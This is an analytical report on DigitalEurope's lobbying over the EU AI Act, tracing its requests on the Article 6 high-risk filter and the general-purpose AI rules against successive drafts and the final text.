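# How much did DigitalEurope influence the EU AI Act?

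## DigitalEurope, the making of the AI Act, and how influence is judged

DigitalEurope is a trade association in Brussels that lobbies EU institutions on behalf of companies that make or use digital technology. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The association lobbied on the Act from the first proposal in 2021 to the final text in 2024, and again when the EU amended it in 2026. Parts of the law resemble what DigitalEurope asked for, but it is harder to tell whether its lobbying was the reason. Many companies, associations and governments wanted similar things, and most of the published evidence concerns either the largest technology companies or industry as a whole.

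### The association and its money

DigitalEurope's position paper *AI Act trilogues* (October 2023) ends with a list of the group's members, which were 105 corporations and 41 national trade associations. The corporations include Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple, as well as Siemens, Bosch, Airbus, Bayer, Roche, Banco Santander and Nintendo. The associations include Germany's Bitkom and Britain's techUK.

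NGO critics describe DigitalEurope as a lobby funded by Big Tech, the few very large, mostly American technology companies. In February 2026, the association replied to one of these critics, the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. It said that large technology companies are a small part of its membership, which had by then grown to 120 corporations and 43 national associations (DigitalEurope, 2026). All corporate members pay the same fee, each member has one vote, and the members develop positions collectively.

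DigitalEurope's *Approval of budget 2026* (2025), a memorandum to members, projected an income of €10.1 million, including €7.4 million from membership fees and €900,000 from sponsorship, with no breakdown by sponsor. It also set aside €110,000 against two unpaid full memberships, which implies a fee of about €55,000. At that rate, Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft would together pay about €275,000, or less than 4 per cent of fee income. Big Tech's fees help fund DigitalEurope, but these companies are only a few of more than a hundred payers. The members range from companies with standing policy teams in Brussels to makers of hearing aids. Even with equal fees and votes, they may still do unequal shares of the drafting, because a company with such a team can put far more hours into a working group.

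It is less clear how much of this money goes into lobbying. The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* covered an NGO count of budgets declared in the EU's Transparency Register, which put DigitalEurope among the ten biggest spenders in the digital sector. The whole sector declared €151 million a year. DigitalEurope's total budget covers offices, events and every policy file from batteries to defence, so it gives only an upper limit on its lobbying spending and doesn't show how much went into AI. The register figures are also not fully reliable. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) identifies at least 16 implausibly high entries among 189 organisations declaring €1 million or more, and suggests that other large lobbies may have declared too little.

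### How the law came about and what it regulates

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council of the EU, where the member governments negotiate, adopted its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. Negotiators from the three institutions then met in trilogues, the closed talks that settle the final text of an EU law. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) dates their provisional deal to the fifth round, in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In 2026 the EU amended it through a regulation known as the AI omnibus, mainly to delay and simplify duties.

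Lobbying began before the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission set up an expert group on AI in 2018 and consulted the public on possible rules in 2020. In its first comments on the proposal, DigitalEurope (2021) said it had taken part in the expert group's work. It may therefore have influenced the Commission's first draft, and a comparison of later amendments would miss that influence.

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits. High-risk systems must meet the Act's main duties on safety, documentation and human oversight, and must undergo a conformity assessment before they go on the market. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter transparency duties, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or artificial content. Spam filters, video games and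 most other software face almost no new duties.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and credit. Annex I (Annex II in the drafts) lists existing product laws, including those on machinery and medical devices, so that the Act also covers AI built into those products. DigitalEurope cited a study for the Commission that assumed 10 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk. DigitalEurope added that the vast majority of medical technology products would be. This helps to explain why companies outside the tech industry cared so much about the category. During the negotiations, lawmakers also added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can be used for many tasks. The most capable of these models fall into a stricter systemic risk tier.

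### Counting access

People who study lobbying judge influence in three main ways: measuring a group's access to policymakers, comparing its requests with the finished law, and tracing who proposed which words and when.

Access is the easiest to count, and Corporate Europe Observatory has produced the best-known figures for AI. Its February 2023 report, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), draws on 35,287 lobby meetings that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had published by mid-January. The descriptions of 1,012 meetings, with 551 different lobbyists, mentioned AI or Parliament's special committee on AI. Companies held 391 of the 1,012 and trade associations 174, together 56 per cent. Civil society groups held 130, and academics and think tanks 127.

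One way to judge whether 56 per cent is high is to compare it with industry's share of submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions from organisations located in the EU, of which businesses and their associations had sent about 40 per cent. Industry's share of the meetings was well above its share of these submissions, although the two sets of organisations are not the same.

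DigitalEurope is not among the ten lobbyists with the most meetings. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. The lowest-ranked groups in the top ten had nine each, so DigitalEurope can have had at most eight meetings under its own name in these data. But six of its members, Google, Microsoft, Siemens, Meta, Bosch and Huawei, were in the top ten and held 82 meetings between them. The meeting logs do not record whether a Siemens lobbyist, for example, raised Siemens's own concerns or argued for the position agreed within DigitalEurope.

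The logs have other gaps, most of which Schyns pointed out herself. Only the MEPs in charge of a file, the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs, had to publish their meetings, and some did so only after she contacted them. Parliamentary assistants did not have to report at all, yet one of them told her that assistants and political advisers do the drafting. Diplomats in the Council did not have to declare anything either. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* reports that MEPs enter the organisation's own office under several different names, so their logs cannot be matched consistently with the register. The same problem could easily affect DigitalEurope, whose name people also write as DIGITALEUROPE or Digital Europe.

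Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, gave a second set of figures. Senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year: 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Industry's share of MEPs' meetings had risen to two-thirds (185 of the 277 recorded by 12 October). The article is about Big Tech, whose companies filled the top five places for Commission meetings, and it does not mention DigitalEurope. DigitalEurope told its members that 11 Commissioners and 35 ministers had engaged directly in its activities in 2025, but those figures are of little help for the Act because they cover every subject and date from after it passed.

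On average, more meetings probably do mean more influence. In a working paper on EU lobbying, Logeart (2025) compared similar organisations and found that those with access to policymakers were more likely to succeed, especially if they had many meetings or met senior officials. She attributed the effect mainly to political connections and less to the information that lobbyists provide. To find out whether a particular group obtained a particular article, one has to read the law, because an average across organisations cannot show this.

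### Comparing requests with the text

Political scientists call a close fit between what a group wanted and what it got preference attainment. They measure it by listing the group's requests and scoring how far the adopted text is from them. The score depends a good deal on which requests they list. In August 2021 DigitalEurope endorsed the Act's focus on high-risk uses and a ban on clearly harmful practices, but the Commission had already proposed both, so counting them as successes would overstate the association's influence. The score can also understate a group's success if the group asked for more than it expected and got what it privately hoped for.

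Even a real match between DigitalEurope's requests and the Act does not by itself show that the group influenced the text, since other lobbies may have asked for the same thing. In autumn 2022, the governments in the Council were debating whether to put duties on general-purpose AI. Microsoft wrote that the Act needed no special section on it. BusinessEurope, the general employers' federation, objected to broad regulation, and the software lobby BSA organised a letter against the proposals. The US government sent a paper with similar concerns. Schyns mentions DigitalEurope only in passing among them, citing its view that responsibility should go to "the right actor in the AI value chain".

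The consultation data suggest that such overlap was common. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each respondent's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how important various mandatory requirements were. Technology businesses averaged 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that was not statistically significant. The questions were broad and were asked a year before the proposal, so respondents who agreed on them could still have disagreed over individual clauses. Still, the answers give little reason to expect that a text friendly to industry would show the influence of one association in particular.

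Governments also had their own motives. France wanted to build a national AI industry around the start-up Mistral AI. Corporate Europe Observatory itself reported that Paris, later with German and Italian support, pressed for lighter rules on foundation models, the drafts' usual term for general-purpose models. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) likewise describes President Macron's open lobbying for open-source developers alongside lobbying by Big Tech and by LAION, a German non-profit that promotes open-source AI. A government that already shares a lobby's goals needs little persuading, though it may still borrow the lobby's arguments or wording.

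The timing of a request also affects what it can show about influence. In October 2023 DigitalEurope urged the negotiators to keep Parliament's "significant risk" test for the uses in Annex III, but Parliament had adopted that test four months earlier. The association may have helped the test survive the trilogues, but this request cannot have been its source. DigitalEurope's August 2021 request to keep "ancillary or trivial" uses out of the high-risk list is better evidence of influence, because it came before either the Council or Parliament had settled its position.

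### Tracing who proposed what

In process tracing, researchers use dates like these to reconstruct the sequence of proposals, meetings and drafts and look for the point at which an idea entered the text. The method works best when it turns up documents. TIME magazine used freedom of information requests to obtain the amendments that OpenAI had suggested to EU officials, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* reports that some of them later appeared in the text. No comparable documents have come to light for DigitalEurope and the AI Act, although the association does track its amendments. For a law on sustainability reporting, it told its members that MEPs had tabled 8 of its 13 amendments. That doesn't mean the amendments were adopted, and staff have reason to present results generously because their performance assessment depends on members' view of their policy impact, but an outsider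 could at least check the claim.

Much of the evidence about who influenced the AI Act is not public. Trilogues are closed, and MEPs, unlike the Commission, do not have to answer freedom of information requests about their meetings. The documents that are available can support more than one explanation. For example, on 13 October 2023 Microsoft sent governments a paper asking that the Act cover only the most capable foundation models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks and had adapted its request to them. The timing is also consistent with Microsoft having suggested the idea. Only the unpublished drafts and private conversations could show which explanation is right.

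Full accounts differ in the same way. Corporate Europe Observatory, writing before the December deal and so judging only drafts, credited Big Tech with weakening the rules on foundation models and gaining a way out of the high-risk category. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, traced the general-purpose rules through to the deal and argued that lawmakers held firm against the multinationals until June 2023, giving way only after European start-ups such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha had won over their home governments. Neither account gives DigitalEurope a leading role.

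### What academics have studied

There is little academic work on lobbying over the Act. The article by Tallberg and colleagues in *Business and Politics* systematically measures what organisations wanted, but not what they got. Businesses favoured mandatory requirements less strongly than NGOs (4.18 against 4.72), although both groups were near the top of the scale. DigitalEurope appears once, in a quotation asking lawmakers to avoid burdensome requirements.

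The attempts to measure lobbying success or influence come mostly from students. For a master's thesis at Lund, *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, Loehr (2022) used software to analyse the public consultation and found that civil society groups had done better than expected. That fits poorly with a simple account of industry capture, but it concerns the stage before the Council and Parliament rewrote the proposal. *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), a master's dissertation in Lisbon, covers part of the later period. Padeiro interviewed seven national representatives in the Council about Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. All seven said that position papers played a critical role. Some said this was because the papers explained technical points that officials could not easily work out alone, and others because the volume of papers caused confusion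 and delay. Two noted that the companies often worked in coalitions through industry associations, of which DigitalEurope is one. But Padeiro assumed from the start that lobbying had influenced the Act, so his interviews are better evidence of how the companies lobbied than of whether it worked.

No peer-reviewed study appears to trace individual lobbies' requests through to the final text. Reviewing the literature in 2025, Wang found that studies of the Act's making either mapped preferences without following them through the negotiations, or followed the negotiations but focused mainly on values such as fundamental rights. None of the studies described here examines DigitalEurope separately. Any judgement about the association's influence therefore has to start by comparing its dated position papers with the successive drafts of each provision.

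## High-risk classification and the Article 6 filter

A company that sells an AI system for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, must normally meet all of the Act's high-risk duties. The Article 6 filter is an exception that lets the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) conclude that the system is not high-risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such exception. The Council and Parliament each added one, and negotiators agreed on a combined version on 24 October 2023. DigitalEurope had published detailed requests on the rule eight days earlier. Several of the Council's negotiating notes from those weeks are now public, so outsiders can check the order of events.

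### How the rule changed

Two hypothetical products for handling job applications show how the versions differ. A ranking tool scores candidates by how well they suit a job, while a filing tool only converts CVs into a common layout and stores them under the right vacancy.

The Commission's text classified every system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. Recruitment is on the list, so both tools would have had to meet the full set of duties, even though the filing tool does not assess anyone.

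The Council's version of December 2022 excluded a system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a presidency note of 25 September that sets the institutions' texts side by side, includes the recital (an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret an EU law) explaining this phrase. The recital gave translation and document management as examples of accessory output, and added that information from profiling would not typically qualify. Under this test, the filing tool would probably have escaped the high-risk category, but the ranking tool probably would not have. The Commission would have had a year to settle the details in binding rules.

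Parliament's June 2023 position instead treated an Annex III system as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that saw no such risk would have had to send a reasoned notification to the national authority, which had three months to object. The vendor of the ranking tool could have argued that a recruiter always makes the final choice, sent in a one-page summary and started selling at once. But it would have faced a fine if it had misclassified the tool and sold it before the three months ended.

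By late September the Council presidency had drafted a compromise. Annex III systems would be high-risk by default, and a provider could exempt its system only by meeting one of three conditions. A provider claiming the exemption would have to document its reasoning, show the documents to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profiled people would always be high-risk.

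The final law keeps this structure. Under Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies where the system meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
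- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to one of the Annex III uses.

The recitals give an example of each: spotting duplicate applications, improving the language of a finished document, checking afterwards whether a teacher departed from their usual grading pattern, and translating documents before someone assesses them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces these recitals alongside the article.

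None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, and a tool that scores candidates does this almost by definition. The ranking tool is therefore high-risk, however carefully a recruiter reviews its scores. The European Commission's general page about the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The filing tool can probably use the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Under Article 6(4), its vendor must document its assessment that the tool is not high-risk before selling it, register the system, and hand over the documentation if an authority asks for it.

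The final law is stricter on the ranking tool than Parliament's version, which would have let the vendor argue that the risk was not significant. It is more lenient on the filing tool than the Commission's proposal and, apart from the registration requirement, about as lenient as the Council's version.

### DigitalEurope's requests and the final text

In its paper of 16 October 2023, DigitalEurope proposed merging the Council's and Parliament's approaches. A system would be high-risk only if it both posed a significant risk of harm and either made decisions autonomously or directly informed them, "materially influencing decisions" and reducing a person's own say in them.

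DigitalEurope also wanted to replace Parliament's notification procedure with a requirement that providers document their assessment and give it to authorities on request. It compared this to a clause in the EU's standard contracts for transferring personal data abroad. It argued that authorities lacked the staff and money to review what could be hundreds of notifications a month, and that the procedure would amount to an unintended system of pre-market approval, with delays of up to 12 months.

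This argument was partly overstated. Parliament's recital said providers could sell at any time after notifying, and only providers claiming an exemption would have had to notify. The threat of a fine would still have given cautious companies a reason to wait out the three months.

The table sets the main requests beside the September draft and the law.

| DigitalEurope, 16 October 2023 | Presidency draft, 25 September 2023 | Final Act |
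|---|---|---|
| High-risk only if the system poses a significant risk and also materially influences decisions | High-risk by default; exempt under any of three conditions | High-risk by default; exempt under any of four conditions; mentions material influence on decisions |
| Providers assess their own systems | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation on request replaces notification | Yes | Yes |
| No mention of registering exempt systems | Registration in an EU database | Registration in an EU database |
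| No special rule for profiling | Profiling always high-risk | Profiling always high-risk |
| No new Annex III uses on grounds of harm to the environment, democracy or the rule of law | Only health, safety and fundamental rights count | Only health, safety and fundamental rights count |

DigitalEurope got self-assessment and the end of notification in full. It also got the outcome it wanted on the criteria for adding new uses to Annex III. Parliament wanted to extend those criteria, but the Commission and the Council had never proposed doing so.

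DigitalEurope got only part of its main request. Significant risk and material influence both appear in the final text, but as grounds for an exemption. Under DigitalEurope's formula, a system that shaped decisions about people would have stayed outside the high-risk category if its provider judged the risk less than significant. Under the Act, the system must also meet one of four fairly specific conditions, and it cannot be exempted if it profiles people. This difference matters most for products that score job applicants or borrowers, which are probably among the most valuable on the high-risk list.

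In August 2021, DigitalEurope complained that "various notification and registration duties" would often make little sense for software and would burden providers disproportionately. The final Act drops notification for exempt systems but, against the association's wishes, requires their providers to register.

DigitalEurope had mixed results on the contents of Annex III as well. In October 2023 it objected to two of Parliament's additions, systems for influencing elections and the recommender systems of large social media platforms, because the Digital Services Act already covered those risks. The final list leaves out recommender systems but includes systems intended to influence elections.

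### What the dates show

This is a fairly good score for preference attainment, but the order of events makes it much weaker evidence of influence. The presidency's draft of 25 September already included self-assessment, documentation on request and the end of notification, three weeks before DigitalEurope published its paper. Member governments gave the presidency a revised mandate on 29 September. The third trilogue, on 2 and 3 October, ended without agreement on classification, and the Council of the European Union's next *Preparation for the trilogue* note (2023), dated 17 October, shows that the presidency still intended to negotiate from that mandate. The two sides agreed on the mechanism a week later, according to the Council's *Preparation for the trilogue* note of 24 November (2023).

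DigitalEurope does not seem to have tailored its paper to the draft. It cited an older version of the negotiating table and argued against notification without mentioning the three conditions or the proposed register. The September note had restricted circulation, so the association may not have seen it. Or it may have thought Parliament's procedure worth attacking while the talks remained open. Either way, the October paper cannot be the source of the compromise's main features, though it may have encouraged negotiators to keep them.

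A negotiator could have taken the phrase "materially influencing" from DigitalEurope's paper. It appears in the paper's formula and in the final law, but not in the September draft. But the phrase is ordinary legal English, and the idea was already in the Council's 2022 text, which treated an output as accessory when it had little importance for the decision. Negotiators also had their own reasons for reworking the conditions in October. The presidency had reported that Parliament wanted looser criteria, to give providers more freedom in classifying their systems. The final conditions are looser. A narrow procedural task no longer has to be "of low complexity", and the condition about patterns in earlier decisions is new. DigitalEurope's paper had asked for neither change.

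Earlier lobbying is harder to rule out. In August 2021 DigitalEurope warned that Annex III might cover "ancillary or trivial" uses of AI. For example, the entry on managing critical infrastructure, as written, could have included a utility's office management software. "Ancillary" is close in meaning to "accessory", the word in the text the Council adopted sixteen months later. But DigitalEurope wanted lawmakers to define the listed uses more concretely and did not propose that companies should assess themselves. It promised a fuller analysis with concrete recommendations later. The 2021 comments show only that the association raised the problem early. The material it sent to governments during 2022, while they were drafting the exclusion, would be much better evidence than either of these papers.

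Other companies made the same case. Microsoft, a DigitalEurope member, supported Parliament's approach but objected to notification, saying authorities lacked the resources. It wanted companies to assess their systems internally and give authorities the result on request, almost exactly DigitalEurope's proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory, which described Microsoft's paper, also found that Uber had complained to the Commission that all AI systems used in employment were high-risk "instead of a case-by-case assessment". Snap objected to the classification of biometric categorisation, and Spotify had concerns about the high-risk categories in general. Microsoft may have shaped DigitalEurope's position, or the two may have worked from a common one.

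Some DigitalEurope members outside Big Tech also had direct reasons to care about the entries on employment and credit. In 2021 the group's members included SAP and Workday, which sell personnel software, and the bank HSBC.

### The case against the filter and the case for it

Corporate Europe Observatory called the filter a "major win for Big Tech", and on 7 September 2023, 118 civil society organisations published a joint statement against it (Amnesty International, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, 2023; AlgorithmWatch, same title, 2023). The signatories, who included BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi, blamed lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players" but did not name DigitalEurope. They wanted lawmakers to restore the Commission's original rule, mainly because the filter let companies decide whether the law applied to them. They also expected countries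 to interpret "high-risk" differently, authorities to lack the resources to check companies' assessments, and unscrupulous developers to gain an advantage over responsible ones.

The statement came out before the September draft, so its signatories were criticising the Council's and Parliament's versions. The later text meets some of their concerns. Providers can no longer rely on a general claim of low risk, profiling tools cannot use the exemption, and authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But oversight of providers' reasoning is weaker than in Parliament's version, which required providers to send it to an authority and gave the authority three months to review it and object. Under the Act, an authority sees that documentation only if it asks for it. The NGOs and DigitalEurope agreed that regulators were short of staff, but the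 NGOs concluded that self-assessment could not be trusted, while DigitalEurope argued against making authorities review every notification.

Parliament's own lawyers were also worried. In a document of 13 October 2023, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, they wrote that the compromise "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether their systems were high-risk, which seemed to conflict with the Act's general aim. Corporate Europe Observatory called the document a legal opinion. However, Schmalenberger's *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’* (2023), which records a request for the document, includes Parliament's reply that its Legal Service had produced only an informal "non-paper", not a formal opinion. The criticism may still be right, but its informal status made it easier for negotiators to set aside. Digital Watch's *EU’s AI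 Act* reported that the leading MEPs did so and presented a revised version that kept the filter.

The case for the filter rests on products like the filing tool. Annex III describes areas of use broadly, so without the filter, a company that makes translation or document software for a court, school or personnel department could face the same duties as one whose software grades exams. Industry groups think the Act is still too broad with the filter. The tech lobby group CCIA published a study by the law professor Martin Ebers, which concluded that the high-risk classification lacks adequate empirical support.

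This is a good argument for excluding trivial tools, but a weaker one for letting providers make the decision. Lawmakers could have narrowed the list, as DigitalEurope suggested in 2021, or kept Parliament's notification requirement and given authorities enough staff to handle it. Narrowing the list would have required lawmakers to foresee many products, and the extra staff would have cost money that national governments had not promised. Self-assessment avoids both problems but depends heavily on authorities checking afterwards.

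### What the filter is worth in 2026

How much providers gain depends on how regulators interpret the four conditions. Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines with practical examples. The Commission missed that date and released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Guidelines cannot change the law, but the law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), called these the most detailed indication so far of how regulators are likely to apply it.

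Under the draft, the exemption is narrow. The Commission's examples of exempt systems include tools that classify documents, reorganise information or supply references to regulations, according to a summary by another law firm, ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Such tools must not assess the individual case or affect the content of the final decision. On this reading, the filing tool is still exempt, but a vendor that added a feature to flag the most promising CVs would probably lose the exemption. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, tells companies to reassess any system they had treated as out of scope because it only ranks, filters or prepares material for a human decision.

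MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that business groups feared the draft guidelines would bring more systems under the high-risk label. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, an NGO, warned that several of the examples could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy expected a final version by the end of 2026. In September the Commission's online checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still referred to draft guidelines. No final version appears to have followed by early December, so the Commission could still widen the exemption.

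In November 2025 the Commission proposed, as part of the AI omnibus, that providers using the filter should no longer have to register their systems. Parliament and the Council refused and kept the duty in the deal that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) dates to 7 May 2026. A provider that uses the filter avoids the conformity assessment and the other high-risk duties, but it still has to make an entry in the database. The September 2023 draft required that entry to state which condition the provider relied on and to summarise its reasons.

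No provider has needed the filter yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. After that, the database entries should let outsiders count the systems that companies have exempted for the first time, except those in areas such as policing and migration, which go into a non-public section.

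## Rules for general-purpose AI and the code of practice

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. It sorted AI systems by their use, and a model that can draft contracts, write software and rank job applicants has no single use. DigitalEurope tried to keep new duties for these models out of the Act, but it had less success than in its effort to narrow the duties the Commission had already proposed for high-risk systems.

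### From no rules to two tiers

In May 2022, before ChatGPT came out, governments discussed a French draft that defined general-purpose systems and covered those released as open-source software, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council's position that December went further, but it delayed high-risk duties for general-purpose systems until the Commission had assessed the impact and set out the details in an implementing act, a set of binding rules that the Commission adopts under powers in the main law (Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022)). Schyns attributed the delay to Big Tech's lobbying.

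In March 2023 Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. The conservative MEP Axel Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities. By June Parliament had dropped the proposal and adopted a separate article on foundation models, a change that Corporate Europe Observatory attributed to pressure from large technology companies.

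That article, 28b, was still demanding. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, required providers of all foundation models, including open-source ones, to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They also had to check their training data for bias, test the model with the help of independent experts, limit energy use, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Providers of models that generate content such as text or images also had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted data used in training.

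In October the negotiators considered dividing models into tiers, with regular outside checks for "very capable" ones. France, Germany and Italy then objected to binding rules for any foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. In a joint paper that November, the three governments instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation," under which developers would publish descriptions of their models and follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions.

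The Council presidency proposed a compromise on 28 November. Its draft, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), would have made codes of practice the main way to comply, required every provider to evaluate its model, and added duties for models with systemic risk. The presidency also asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models. Negotiators settled the matter in talks that ended late on 8 December.

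### What the Act requires

Articles 51 to 56 set two levels of duty. Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. As the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out, they must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its limits and meet their own duties;
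- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model and they publish its weights (the numbers it learns in training), its architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

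A model falls into the systemic risk tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has an equivalent impact. Because capability is hard to measure directly, the law uses the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. Each operation is a calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations a second would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. In 2025 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

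Providers can contest the presumption by showing that their model's capabilities do not create a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Otherwise, they have four more duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must test the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

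Article 56 provides for a voluntary code of practice that describes how providers can meet these binding duties. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

### DigitalEurope's requests and the result

In October 2023 DigitalEurope asked for a "light-touch approach". It opposed treating systems without an intended purpose as high-risk. It wanted duties on models to focus on sharing information with the companies that use them, and it asked for an exemption for open-source foundation models. It also opposed a new transparency rule on copyrighted training data, because the EU's Copyright Directive already let rights holders opt out.

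A month later, on 23 November, DigitalEurope and 32 national associations issued a joint statement, *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). They supported "recent moves by Member States" to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. They also argued that the concept of "high-impact" models "cannot be measured and is not future proof".

| DigitalEurope's request | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act | Result |
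|---|---|---|---|
| No high-risk status by default | Separate duties for foundation models | Separate duties for models; a system's high-risk status depends on its use | Met |
| Duties limited to sharing information | Risk, data, testing, energy and registration duties for every foundation model | Documentation and copyright duties for all; testing, risk and security duties for the top tier | Partly met |
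| Open-source exemption | None | Exemption from documentation only, and not for the top tier | Partly met |
| No new copyright transparency | Public summary of copyrighted training data | Public summary of training content and a copyright policy | Refused |
| No "high-impact" category | No such category | Systemic risk tier | Refused |

The one request that DigitalEurope got in full was partly an effort to keep rules out of the Act. Parliament had already dropped high-risk status by default four months before the October paper, but the Council still planned to set requirements through later implementing acts. The presidency's November draft kept a version of that plan and would have applied adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers could use directly for a high-risk purpose. The final chapter on general-purpose models has no such clause.

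On copyright, the final Act was worse for DigitalEurope than Parliament's text. Article 28b of that text required a summary only for generative models, and only of training data protected by copyright. The final Act requires a summary of the training content of every general-purpose model, whether or not copyright protects that content.

DigitalEurope's objection to the "high-impact" category had some merit. Computing power is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and the Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks. The law addresses this by letting providers contest the presumption and letting the Commission change the threshold or designate more models. This makes the category workable but leaves companies less certain which models it will cover in a few years.

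The last ten days of negotiation loosened some rules and tightened others. Compared with the November draft, ordinary models no longer needed an evaluation, and open-source models gained their partial exemption. But negotiators lowered the threshold for the top tier from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which brings in more models, and required testing to include deliberate attacks. The draft would also have given companies that followed an approved code a legal presumption that they complied, but the final Act reserves that presumption for harmonised European standards. Nothing in these changes suggests that the joint statement of 23 November influenced them. The presidency's draft, published five days after the statement, already included the high-impact category and the copyright summary that the statement had opposed.

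### Did industry lose?

DigitalEurope described the deal as a defeat. In *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023), director general Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl said the association had supported regulating uses of AI, not the technology itself, and that "the last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models has turned this on its head". She said companies would spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on engineers.

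Other industry groups agreed. Bitkom (2023) said that the compromise went too far on generative AI and regulated models regardless of how they were used. It welcomed codes of practice but complained that the law rigidly fixed most of the requirements. CCIA Europe's *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) objected to "stringent obligations" on developers of cutting-edge models but welcomed the option to show that a system is not high-risk. DOT Europe (2023), which represents internet companies, regretted a "significant departure" from the risk-based approach.

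If the Commission's 2021 proposal is the baseline, the rules for general-purpose AI became stricter, because the proposal put no duties on model developers and the final Act puts binding duties on all of them. BusinessEurope had argued from the same baseline in 2022, noting that the Commission's draft left general-purpose AI out.

But complaints are weak evidence of defeat. Lobbies have good reason to protest while details remain open, and DigitalEurope and CCIA both called for improvements in the technical drafting still to come. DOT Europe's statement is dated 7 December, a day before negotiators reached the deal, which suggests that the group wrote its complaint in advance. Rights advocates were unhappy too, and both sides could not have lost everything. Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, quoted BEUC's complaint that the Act left products such as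 virtual assistants "basically unregulated".

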